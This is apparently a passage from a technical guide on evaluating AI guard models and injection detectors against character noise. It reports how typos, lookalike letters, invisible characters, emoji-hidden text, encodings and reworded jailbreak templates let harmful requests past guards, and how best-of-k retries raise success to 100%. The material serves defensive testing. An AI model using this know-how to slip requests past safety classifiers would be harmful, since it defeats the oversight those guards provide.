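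Because the effect fades, the position of a typo matters. For one probe, which took its reading at the end of the user's message, an average of 3.3 small edits, mostly near that point, cut the detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. A second probe, which averaged over the whole message, lost only 0.3 points to the same edits but 16.8 points when every second word had a typo. A language model acting as judge found that the intent survived in 94.6% of the altered pairs it checked, so changes in meaning probably explain only a small part of these losses. A test that always puts its typos in the same place could miss either weakness.

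### Why a guard may fail where the protected model succeeds

Some applications clean up text before a model reads it. Deleting invisible characters repairs words that those characters had split. But it helps the attacker when the invisible characters carry the message, because the guard then receives blank or harmless text while the protected model may receive the original. A tester therefore needs a record of the exact text that reached each model. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has no clean-up step, according to Oblakov and colleagues, so its results show how the guard model alone handles noise.

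Noise also increases the number of tokens in a text, so less of it fits within a guard's input limit. In the tests of AI-text detectors in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), a 512-token limit cut off 5.2% of clean texts, 87.3% of texts with lookalike letters and 99.4% of texts with invisible spaces. Prompt Guard 2 has the same limit, so a request that fits when clean may lose its last part when noisy unless the application splits long texts.

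Which end of the prompt the application cuts also matters. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's prompt starts with the policy and ends with the text to be judged. Oblakov and colleagues warn that trimming the end would remove that text, while trimming the start would remove the policy.

Gaps in training data are another cause. People who type in both Russian and English sometimes leave the keyboard in the wrong language and type nonsense. Oblakov and colleagues included such text in training but converted a few letters differently in their test set. An early build of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered in this way. After the team matched the two conversions and rebalanced the training data, the released version missed 12.5%. The builds differ in other ways, so the mismatch may not explain the whole change. In a separate experiment on earlier builds, removing this kind of text from training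 raised the miss rate from 35.7% to 62.6%. This also suggests that the model had learned one particular conversion rather than how to read scrambled text in general.

Guards are also usually smaller than the models they protect. Zhuo and colleagues measured how much size matters by giving several models unaltered mathematics problems split into one character per token, so that only the tokenisation was unusual.

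| Model | Problems solved, normal tokens | Problems solved, one character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The largest Qwen3 model lost less than 3 points, while the smallest lost more than half of its accuracy. HiveTraceGuard-Pro is a fine-tuned version of the smallest model, and Llama Guard 3 8B is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for guards, because a model must get every number right to solve a sum but needs only the gist to judge a request.

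A guard may also handle noise worse than the table suggests. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B solved 57.5% of the problems when one invisible character followed each visible one, and 72.8% when Zhuo and colleagues told it to remove the noise first. A guard that gives its verdict in its first token cannot write out a clean version beforehand, so it presumably cannot benefit from such an instruction.

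The protected model can't always read noisy text either. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a paper on making exam questions hard for chatbots, reports that popular models can read many lookalike characters. It also gives one example of a failure, in which Google's Gemini didn't recognise a version of the digit 7 that people can read easily. Longer altered text is also harder for models to read. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems that Zhuo and colleagues had filled with invisible characters, but only 5.2% when a long introduction, altered in the same way, came first. A heavily altered jailbreak of several paragraphs may therefore get past the guard but be unreadable to the model behind it.

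Even so, altered requests succeed often enough to matter. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that obfuscated requests drew some harmful answers from all seven models it tested, including four that had given none to direct requests. The obfuscated requests included ciphers and foreign languages, so character noise accounts for only part of the result. In an example from David and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B stopped refusing a malicious prompt once every second word contained a typo. Heavy noise can therefore weaken the model's own refusals as well as the guard.

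A tester can investigate these causes with a harmless sentence that contains the noise. Comparing the sentence before and after preprocessing shows whether characters disappeared, and counting its tokens shows how finely the tokenizer split it. Asking the protected model to repeat the sentence in normal spelling shows whether it can read that kind of noise.

### Classes of noise

It helps to report results by class, because an average over all kinds of noise hides which part of the system failed.

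| Class | What changes | What a tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Missing, extra, swapped or neighbouring letters | Whether the guard copes with mistakes that ordinary users make |
| Lookalike and accented characters | Letters become similar symbols, digits or accented forms | Whether the guard treats variants of a letter as the same letter |
| Invisible characters | The text gains characters that readers cannot see | Whether the application removes them before the guard reads the text |
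| Spacing | Gaps or punctuation appear inside words | Whether the guard can recognise a word from separate letters |
| Reordering | Letters or syllables change places, or the stored order differs from the displayed order | Whether the guard and the protected model read the same sequence |
| Encodings and hidden text | A code replaces the whole text, or other characters conceal it | Whether the guard receives a readable message, and whether the protected model can decode it |

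Results for typing errors should be reported separately because these errors occur without an attacker. David and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or grammatical noise. If typing errors alone get harmful requests past a guard, some will get past it even when the user isn't trying to evade it.

For encodings and hidden text, tests also need to measure whether the protected model acts on messages the guard misses. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests whether five models from two providers act on instructions written in invisible characters. The highest compliance rates, between 69% and 100%, occurred only when the prompt also explained how to decode the text, and the guard may be able to see that explanation. Access to tools also made a large difference, because a model that can run code can decode text it would otherwise ignore.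 A missed message is therefore more dangerous when the guard protects an agent than when it protects a plain chatbot.

Differences within a class can be large. Oblakov and colleagues ran 345 harmful Russian requests through HiveTraceGuard-Pro clean and in eight altered forms:

| Form of the request | FNR | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.1% | – |
| All lower case | 4.6% | No |
| All capitals | 7.0% | No |
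| Latin letters for Russian ones | 8.1% | Yes |
| Inserted symbols | 9.9% | Yes |
| Replaced symbols | 12.2% | Yes |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 12.5% | Yes |
| Random capitals | 13.6% | Yes |
| Informal rewriting | 30.7% | No |

The guard missed more requests with random capitals than with replaced symbols, although random capitals keep every letter and are easy for a person to read. Training on a kind of noise didn't guarantee a low miss rate, and the guard handled lower case well without having trained on it. It did worst on informal rewriting, which presumably changes the wording as well as the characters. On average, the guard missed 12.3% of altered requests across all eight changes, or 9.7% if informal rewriting is excluded.

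### Six detectors and twelve kinds of noise

The noise columns below show the share of altered prompts that each detector labelled benign in the tests by Hackett and colleagues, averaged over their twelve character changes. The clean columns show the share each detector missed without those changes. Only the jailbreak columns clearly cover the same prompts before and after alteration.

| Detector | Injections, clean | Injections, noise | Jailbreaks, clean | Jailbreaks, noise |
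|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.92% | 87.95% | 0% | 91.67% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.69% | 77.32% | 1.29% | 51.39% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.08% | 71.98% | 10.26% | 60.15% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.15% | 70.44% | 0% | 73.08% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | – | – | 12.83% | 72.54% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.85% | 20.26% | – | – |

Detectors' accuracy on clean text was a poor predictor of their performance under character noise. Vijil's detector and Meta's first Prompt Guard caught every clean jailbreak but missed more of the altered ones than any other detector. Azure Prompt Shield missed about a tenth of the clean jailbreaks but caught more of the altered ones than either.

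Protect AI's detector missed 77.32% of altered injections in its earlier version and 20.26% in its later one, a fall of 57 points. Its miss rate on clean injections also fell, by 46 points, so better detection of clean injections may explain most of the gain, and better resistance to noise a smaller part.

The average for version 2 also combines uneven results. Hackett and colleagues report that only two techniques, which hide text inside an emoji or in invisible tag characters, often bypassed the detector. The emoji technique worked every time, and the published averages imply a success rate of at least 51% for the tag technique. That leaves an average of only 4% to 9% for the other ten changes, which is lower than the detector's miss rate on clean text. The clean and altered injections appear to come from different sets, so the altered ones may have been easier to detect. Version 2 may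 also treat odd characters as a sign of attack, in which case it would flag harmless noisy text too.

Averaged over detectors, the techniques range from almost harmless to completely successful:

| Character change | Injections missed | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden in an emoji | 100% | 100% |
| Text hidden in tag characters | 90.15% | 81.79% |
| Digits for letters | 81.18% | 94.62% |
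| Reversed text | 78.69% | 99.23% |
| Upside-down text | 63.54% | 100% |
| Accents, lookalikes, zero-width characters, underlines and full-width letters | 44–76% | 44–76% |
| Random deletion of characters | 26.82% | 7.95% |

The miss rates under random deletion overstate its already small effect, because the detectors also missed some clean prompts. On jailbreaks, the 7.95% rate is 31 misses in 390 trials (78 prompts on each of five detectors). The same detectors missed 19 when the prompts were clean, so deletion added only 12. On injections, the average miss rate was about 24% on clean prompts and 26.82% with deletion.

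At the top of the range, an attack success rate of 100% against every detector suggests that the guards never received the hidden message in a form they could classify. If so, better training on ordinary noisy spelling would not help much. Hackett and colleagues mention limited token support and differences in training data and tokenizers as possible weaknesses, but they didn't run an experiment to separate these explanations.

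Their changes were also heavy. One published example substitutes digits in nearly every word of the prompt. The team argues that language models can still understand such text but acknowledges that it did not measure this rigorously, so it is unknown how many of the missed attacks would have worked. This uncertainty is greatest for hidden text, because the models in *Reverse CAPTCHA* needed so much help to decode it.

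### One typo per keyword

A much lighter kind of noise is enough to weaken many guards. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models (13 guards, plus the general-purpose Mistral 7B with two different prompts) on 100 very unsafe English prompts from the public set SimpleSafetyTests. A program picked out the keywords in each prompt, and the researchers put one random typo in each keyword. They took inserted and replacement letters from neighbouring keys on a standard keyboard, as in real typing mistakes.

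Llama Guard 3 8B was by far the most downloaded of these guards at the time, with 56% of all downloads of guard models from the Hugging Face website. It missed only 1 of the 100 clean prompts. With typos, it missed between 6 and 13:

| Change to the keywords | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 2 | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 8% | 28% |
| Deleted letter | 11% | 27% | 42% |
| Inserted letter | 6% | 17% | 34% |
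| Replaced letter | 13% | 33% | 43% |
| Swapped letters | 9% | 26% | 38% |
| A mix of these | 8% | 28% | 40% |
| Worst result for each prompt | 20% | 50% | 48% |

With 100 prompts, small differences between rows could be due to chance. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the 95% Wilson intervals for 6 misses after insertion (3% to 12%) and 13 after replacement (8% to 21%) overlap, so the model may handle both about equally well. Its increase from 1 miss to 6 after insertion could also be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the increase to 11 after deletion.

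The pattern across models is more reliable. In all eleven models other than IBM's four Granite Guardian models, insertion did less damage than deletion, replacement or swapping. Insertion keeps all the original letters in order, so more of the original text is left for the guard to classify.

Llama Guard 3 8B missed 22% of the harmful prompts when Bassani and Sanchez removed the vowels from the keywords. It missed only 3% when they put spaces between the letters and 4% when they put punctuation there, although both changes break a word into single letters. It rarely flagged harmless prompts altered in these two ways, so it probably recognised the content rather than the disguise. For this guard, missing letters seem to be a bigger problem than split words. This fits Zhuo and colleagues' finding that its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, kept most of its accuracy with one character per token.

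Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose to 32% when each prompt used whichever of six disguises worked best for it, according to the results table. The paper's text gives 30%, but that is the figure for a different guard in the next column of the table, so 32% is probably correct.

Encoding the whole text was far more damaging. Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 71% and 100% of the harmful prompts in three common codes. Some other guards caught every harmful prompt in a particular code, but they also flagged nearly every harmless one, so they too failed to distinguish the two.

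Correcting a prompt's spelling would not help a guard catch indirect wording. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of the prompts that the researchers rewrote by hand with euphemisms and other indirect wording, the same share it missed with the most effective keyword disguise.

The four Granite Guardian models had the lowest miss rates, at most 5% even with the worst typo for each prompt, but they flagged many more harmless prompts when those contained typos. Bassani and Sanchez warn that good results in their test don't prove robustness, because their unsafe prompts are blatant and a guard that recognises a misspelled obvious request may miss a subtler one. They withheld their altered prompts for safety reasons, so other researchers can repeat the method but not the exact test.

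### Taking the best of several attempts

The bottom row of the typo table comes from best-of-several testing. The tester makes several altered versions of each prompt and counts the prompt as missed if the guard lets at least one of them through. For N harmful prompts and k versions, let m(i, j) be 1 if the guard misses version j of prompt i and 0 if it flags it. The two rates are

- miss rate for version j = the sum of m(i, j) over all prompts, divided by N
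- best-of-k miss rate = the number of prompts with at least one m(i, j) equal to 1, divided by N

The single rates limit the best-of-k rate but don't determine it. The best-of-k rate can't be lower than the highest single rate or higher than the sum of the single rates. For Llama Guard 3 8B with five kinds of typo, these limits are 13% and 47%. The rate would have been about 39% if each typo had succeeded independently of the others, but it was 20% because the typos tended to succeed on the same prompts.

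Best-of-several testing can reverse a ranking. ShieldGemma 9B missed more prompts than Llama Guard 2 with every kind of typo, by 10 to 17 points, but its best-of-five rate was slightly lower, at 48% against 50%. ShieldGemma failed repeatedly on much the same prompts, while Llama Guard 2's failures were spread more widely. The two-prompt difference is too small to show that ShieldGemma is safer, but its clear disadvantage on single attempts disappears in best-of-five testing.

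The single-attempt rate estimates how often one typo of a given kind defeats the guard, so it is relevant to accidental mistakes. The best-of-k rate estimates the share of requests that a persistent user could get past the guard within k tries each. Retrying this way requires knowing only whether each attempt worked, not the guard's confidence scores. The best-of-k rate can only rise or stay level as k grows, so a result can't be interpreted without k and a list of the versions tried. An attacker who uses the guard's responses to design the next attempt could succeed more often.

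Under this rule, the best-of-twelve miss rate in Hackett and colleagues' tests is 100% for all six detectors, because text hidden in an emoji passed every detector every time. That includes Protect AI v2, whose average was 20.26%. Without the emoji technique, upside-down text alone would still give 100% on jailbreaks. The average reflects an attacker who picks a technique at random, which is unlikely once one technique is known to work every time.

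### Newer guards

Several of these results are for guards that now have newer versions. Protect AI released version 2 of its detector in April 2024, and Meta has since released Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, the successors to its first Prompt Guard and Llama Guard 3. The old miss rates don't apply to the new versions. Protect AI's miss rate changed considerably between versions, although one or two techniques still work.

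In the broadest comparison from 2026, Oblakov and colleagues tested 15 guards on the 345 Russian requests and their eight altered forms. The table gives the FNR for nine of the guards.

| Guard | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 14% | 21% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 12% | 31% |
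| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety, 4B | 10% | 16% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% |

Twelve of the 15 guards missed more altered requests than unaltered ones, by 6 to 19 points. These increases are much smaller than those Hackett and colleagues found on jailbreaks, but the tests differ in too many ways to conclude that newer guards are more robust. The Russian set contains no hidden text, some of its changes are mild, such as lower case, and most of the guards are larger than the classifiers in the earlier study. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had an advantage because its developers wrote the test set, used it during development and trained the guard on five of the eight changes.

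Model size had a less consistent effect than Zhuo and colleagues' mathematics results suggest. The small YuFeng guard lost 19 points and the large one lost 11. The small and large Qwen3Guard models each lost 7, and the large one did better mainly because it already missed fewer requests without noise.

By contrast, the three Llama Guard models in the comparison missed fewer harmful requests after character noise was added. Llama Guard 4's miss rate fell from 38% to 16%, but its false positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. Noise can hardly make a request's harmful meaning clearer, so at least part of the apparent improvement must come from the guard reacting to the noise itself.

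*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) provides a public test set of English injections that includes digit substitutions, lookalikes and invisible characters. Shire and Kim used it to test seven detectors, including Protect AI v2 and the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2, with each detector's threshold set in advance. Because the test set is fixed, a developer can run the next version of a guard on the same altered prompts and see whether it handles noise better.

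## Checking that a guard reacts to harm and not to noise

When Russian requests contained noise, Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful ones but also flagged more harmless ones. A guard that flagged all unusual text would catch every noisy attack without recognising harm. A low miss rate on noisy text is therefore weak evidence that a guard recognises harm, unless it also passes harmless text with the same noise.

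### Benign controls

To check whether a guard reacts to harm rather than noise, a tester applies the same perturbation at the same strength to harmful and benign items, then reports, for each perturbation, how often the guard misses harmful items and how often it flags benign ones. The altered benign items, called benign controls, should resemble the harmful items in topic, length and style, so that harm is the main difference between the two groups.

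Suppose a guard flags a share q of all texts with a certain kind of noise, regardless of content. Its FPR on those texts is q and its FNR is 1 − q, so the two rates always add up to 100%. A total near 100% therefore means that the guard cannot distinguish harmful from harmless text under that noise, even if one of the rates looks excellent, while a total near zero means that it can.

An FPR measured on clean text cannot replace the control. *DecipherGuard* argues that attack success rates ignore false alarms, and it also reports a false alarm rate. Its test data has 2,000 safe prompts, 1,879 plain unsafe prompts and 18,790 jailbreak prompts. There are exactly ten jailbreak prompts for each plain unsafe prompt, which suggests that only the unsafe prompts were turned into jailbreaks. If so, a guard could flag every disguised prompt, harmful or not, without raising its false alarm rate.

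Testers can also spoil a control by using the guard under test to choose its items. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) discusses an attack study on guards for images and text in which the researchers kept only benign images that the guard had passed and rewrote prompts that caused false alarms. The false positive rate (FPR) on clean inputs was then between 0% and 0.4%. This selection isolates the effect of the attack, but it also produces the near-zero FPR, which therefore doesn't show that the guards rarely over-block.

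### Safe prompts with typos, disguises and codes

Bassani and Sanchez applied the same typos, disguises and codes to 100 safe English prompts as to their 100 unsafe ones. None of the 15 models flagged more than 3 of the safe prompts before they were altered. The table compares two of these models, IBM's Granite Guardian 3 8B and Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B.

| Change | Granite, harmful missed | Granite, safe flagged | Llama Guard, harmful missed | Llama Guard, safe flagged |
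|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Spaces between letters | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Replaced letter | 1% | 27% | 13% | 2% |
| Vowels removed | 1% | 59% | 22% | 2% |
| Syllables swapped | 1% | 62% | 13% | 1% |
| Symbols for letters | 0% | 92% | 10% | 21% |
| Morse code | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Much of Granite Guardian's apparent robustness comes from flagging odd spelling, whether or not the prompt is harmful. On harmful prompts alone, it is almost immune to everything except Morse code. When symbols replaced letters, all four Granite Guardian models missed only 0% or 1% of the harmful prompts, but they also flagged between 92% and 99% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 8B missed more harmful prompts in this spelling but was much better at distinguishing them from safe ones. Its rates of missed harmful prompts and wrongly flagged safe prompts add up to 31%, compared with 92%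 for Granite.

Every guard did worse after this change. The eleven models outside the Granite family flagged between 3% and 58% of safe prompts. ShieldGemma 9B flagged the fewest but missed 41% of the harmful ones, and Mistral 7B flagged the most with one of its two prompts.

The control can also show that a guard is reacting to harm rather than noise. With spaces between the letters, Granite Guardian 3 8B caught every harmful prompt and flagged only one safe prompt, so it must have recognised the words. When the vowels were removed, the same model flagged more than half of the safe prompts. A single verdict for each guard would hide this difference, so a test has to report the share of harmful prompts and the share of safe prompts flagged under each perturbation.

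Morse code produced the oddest result. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged all 200 prompts, harmful and safe, and its 8-billion-parameter sibling flagged none.

Ordinary typos matter more to most operators. When each keyword had one typo, the Granite Guardian models flagged 7% to 62% of the safe prompts, depending on the model and the kind of typo. No other model flagged more than 3%.

### Safe requests in jailbreak templates

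The same method works for jailbreaks. Bassani and Sanchez took 84 templates shared online and filled them with the harmful requests, then with the safe ones. MD-Judge, an academic guard built on Mistral 7B, missed none of the harmful requests but flagged 89% of the safe ones. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B also missed none and flagged 85%. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% and flagged 8%.

Whether these flags are errors depends on the guard's job. Prompt Guard 2 should flag a jailbreak template whatever request is inside it, but a guard that judges content should pass a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, even inside a jailbreak template. Bassani and Sanchez could not determine whether the guards had overfitted to known templates or some of the templates were harmful in themselves. A tester should decide the expected label for such items before running them.

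One published template, DeepInception, hides the request in a set of nested fictional scenes. Bassani and Sanchez tested five versions of it with different settings. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed at most 2% of the harmful requests in any version. It flagged 1% of the safe requests in the science fiction version, 41% in the documentary version and at least 99% in the other three. A tester who tried only the science fiction version would have concluded that the guard judged the request and ignored the story around it.

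The researchers then reworded the template while keeping its logic. In the miss rates below, a request counts as missed if it got through in at least one of the five scenes.

| Guard | Original template, harmful missed | Original template, safe flagged, by scene | Reworded template, harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 92–100% | 29% |
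| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0% | 100% | 51% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 2% | 1–100% | 52% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 27% | 0% | 87% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 0–45% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90% | 0% | 81% |

Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models may have been trained on DeepInception or something similar. The evidence is good for Granite Guardian, whose models flagged nearly everything in the original wording but missed many harmful requests in the new one. It is weaker for ShieldGemma, which flagged no safe requests in the original wording. ShieldGemma's miss rates rose by 47 and 60 points, but Llama Guard 3 8B's rose by 53, so the reworded template may simply be a better attack against most guards. Llama Guard 2 missed slightly fewer requests with it.

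ShieldGemma's results also show why a tester needs both checks. A benign control detects a guard that flags the disguise itself, but only a reworded attack reveals a guard that handles one wording correctly and fails on the next. The two checks would work best together, but the published results for the reworded template cover only harmful requests.

Bassani and Sanchez warn that good results on their unsafe prompts do not establish general robustness, and the same caution applies to their safe prompts. The safe prompts were easy enough that most models flagged none of them without noise. A guard that flags none of 100 safe prompts could still have a true false positive rate of up to 3.7%, based on the 95% Wilson interval. Harmless questions about medicines or locks would probably cause more false alarms, with or without typos.

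### HiveTraceGuard-Pro's two error rates

The September 2026 report on HiveTraceGuard-Pro gives both errors, missed harmful requests and flagged benign ones, for each kind of noise. Oblakov and colleagues paired each harmful Russian request with a benign one from the same field, such as pharmacology for drugs or the history of fascism for fascism. They applied the same eight changes to the 345 harmful requests and about 450 of the benign ones.

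| Form of the request | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, same requests | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Inserted symbols | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Informal rewriting | 10.7% | **30.7%** |
| Replaced symbols | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Latin letters for Russian ones | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | **26.2%** | 12.5% |
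| All eight changes together | 13.9% | 12.3% |

Noise raised both errors, the FPR from 5.3% to 13.9% and the FNR from 4.1% to 12.3%. The two rates never add up to more than about 41%, so the guard could still tell harmful from harmless requests under every change. Typing in the wrong keyboard layout caused the most false alarms, and informal rewriting caused the most missed harmful requests. Writing everything in capitals added only about 3 percentage points to the FNR but more than tripled the FPR, although the words stayed the same, so measuring the FNR alone would have missed the larger effect.

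The report also gives an FPR of 1.6% for clean requests, but this is the wrong baseline here because it covers all 4,234 benign requests, and the team altered only 450 of them. The guard flagged 24 of those 450 (5.3%) when they were clean, but only about 45 of the other 3,784 (1.2%). The altered group was therefore harder even without noise, presumably because its prompts are on the same topics as the harmful ones. On the same 450 requests, noise multiplies false alarms by about 2.6, whereas starting from 1.6% would make the increase appear almost ninefold.

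This problem does not affect the FNR, because the same 345 harmful requests appear in both clean sets. But Llama Guard 4's rise in false alarms from 7% to 24% may be partly due to harder prompts, since the 7% also comes from the larger clean set.

Comparing guards on the altered requests alone avoids the problem. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety and Llama Guard 4 missed almost the same share of altered harmful requests (15%, 16% and 16%), but flagged 5%, 11% and 24% of the altered benign ones. Ranking them by miss rate alone would hide the fact that Llama Guard 4 raised almost five times as many false alarms as Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B.

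Developers who measure only one type of error can also pick the wrong build. The version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro just before the released one missed only 6.1% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, half the released model's rate, but it flagged 35.8% of the benign ones. A larger model doesn't necessarily do better either. Oblakov and colleagues considered using a 32-billion-parameter model to label training data and found that it flagged 82.7% of benign wrong-layout requests in a sample where their own small guard flagged 25.3%.

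### Harmless text that contains attack words

A guard can overreact to words as well as characters. The word "ignore" appears in many prompt injections, and Protect AI v2 classified a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code as an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a test set called NotInject to measure this problem. The final version of the paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses the guard's new name, which the team changed for licensing reasons.

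To find suspicious words, the researchers ranked every word by frequency in a set of benign prompts and in a set of attacks. For each word w they calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is its rank among the benign prompts and R_m its rank among the attacks. Rank 1 is the most frequent word, so a large positive value marks a word that is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had nothing to do with attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around them, and the researchers checked the results by hand. NotInject has 339 items, with 113 sentences for each of three levels: one, two or three trigger words.

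The preprint reports accuracy, converted here into error rates. The ordinary benign prompts and the attacks come from other public sets.

| Guard | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 73.2% | 99.1% | 2.9% |
| Protect AI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 46.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 71.7% |
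| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 22.6% |

Li and Liu compare Protect AI v2's 56.6% accuracy on NotInject with the 50% expected from random guessing. This comparison is misleading because every item in NotInject is benign, so a guard that never flags anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 came close to that score while missing most of the attacks it was tested on. NotInject measures only false alarms, so guards also need to be tested on a set of attacks.

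Comparing results on NotInject and ordinary prompts helps show how much the trigger words matter. The first Prompt Guard flagged nearly all of NotInject but also almost three quarters of ordinary prompts, so trigger words explain only part of its failure. Protect AI v2 flagged NotInject prompts at more than three times the rate of ordinary ones, which points much more clearly to the words. However, the two sets also differ in other ways, and NotInject doesn't include a copy of each sentence without the trigger word.

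Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, used a closer control. They added a word common in attacks to one copy of a benign prompt and a technical word of similar length and grammatical type to another. In models fine-tuned to resist injection, a single attack word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the control words did not. Position also mattered, as one of these models refused 6% of harmless exam questions that came first in a prompt and 90% of those that came second. These refusals came from the models themselves rather than from separate guards, but a guard trained on similar examples could learn the same shortcuts. Benign controls should therefore put the harmless text where the attack would be.

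InjecGuard's developers looked for such shortcuts by giving their first trained model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can hardly be an attack, so any token the model flagged pointed to a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. Its FPR on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and it missed slightly fewer attacks.

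Part of that bias had come from an earlier change to the training data. Adding 435 injections in formats such as email and CSV cut the share of attacks missed from 29.8% to 24.1%, but it also raised the false positive rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. The team saw this increase only because it also tested on benign inputs.

However, NotInject is not an independent test of InjecGuard. The same language model wrote both the test sentences and the extra training sentences from the same instructions, so the guard may have partly learned their style. The FPR on ordinary benign prompts also fell, from 18.6% to 14.3%, which suggests that some of the improvement is real. *CAPTURE* (2025) makes the test more realistic by placing NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests from six application domains.

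Newer guards overreact less to these words. Mozilla's documentation lists a false positive rate on NotInject of 3.2% for *Prompt Guard 2* and 8.4% for *PIGuard*, with a contamination warning for the PIGuard figure. These rates are consistent with 3 and 8 false alarms in a sample of 95, so the difference could be due to chance. Prompt Guard 2's low rate is also consistent with its narrower scope, which probably makes it miss more injections. On another injection set, Mozilla reports F1 scores of 0.24 for Prompt Guard 2 and 0.80 for PIGuard. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms.

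### What false alarms cost

False alarms caused by noise affect some users more than others. Bassani and Sanchez warn that treating text as unsafe because it departs from well-formed English "may have unintended consequences". People whose disabilities make typing difficult and people writing in a second language are likely to be affected, since they may make more of the errors that trigger some guards. People who switch between scripts face a more specific risk, because HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 26.2% of benign requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout and 13.1% of those in Latin letters. Neither team measured false alarms by group of users, so the size of the difference is unknown.

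Even with a modest FPR, the chance of a false alarm grows over a conversation. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B flagged 1% of clean safe prompts and 10% of those with a letter missing from each keyword. If each message had an independent chance of a false alarm at those rates, a user who made no typos would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 messages, and a user who made such typos in every message would have an 88% chance. Few people make that many typos, but the example shows how a small difference per message can make a service hard to use.

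How much a guard's errors affect the operator also depends on how rare harmful messages are. Suppose an application handles 100,000 user turns, of which 100 are harmful, and the guard has HiveTraceGuard-Pro's clean error rates of 1.6% and 4.1%. The 1.6% rate is the better FPR to use here because the example concerns general traffic, not the effect of noise on a particular group of prompts.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
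|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful turns** | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| **Benign turns** | 1,598 | 98,302 | 99,900 |
| **All turns** | 1,694 | 98,306 | 100,000 |

The guard catches nearly all the harmful turns, but only about 6% of the turns it flags are harmful. The general formula, with π as the share of harmful turns, is

share of flags that are correct = π(1 − FNR) / (π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR)

The same guard would be right in 98% of its flags on a test set that is half harmful, because the mix of text is different. In the application, blocking everything the guard flags would turn away about 17 harmless messages for each harmful one. If staff review the flags instead, they read 1,694 messages to find 96 harmful ones.

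The FPR would have to fall to about 0.1% for false alarms to be as few as catches. To confirm that rate with the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval, a guard would have to pass about 4,000 benign items without a false alarm. The 100 safe prompts in Bassani and Sanchez's test and the 339 items in NotInject are enough to expose a guard that over-blocks badly, but far too few to show that false alarms are rare enough for a busy service.

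## Testing with injected instructions

Injected instructions can target either the protected model or the guard itself. To test detection, a tester checks whether the guard flags instructions meant for the model, such as a line in a web page that tells an agent to forward a file. A separate test checks whether text in the content can change the guard's own verdict, for example by telling it to answer "safe". Detection results don't measure how often the guard resists such text, so each test needs its own attacks and controls.

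### Why the label depends on context

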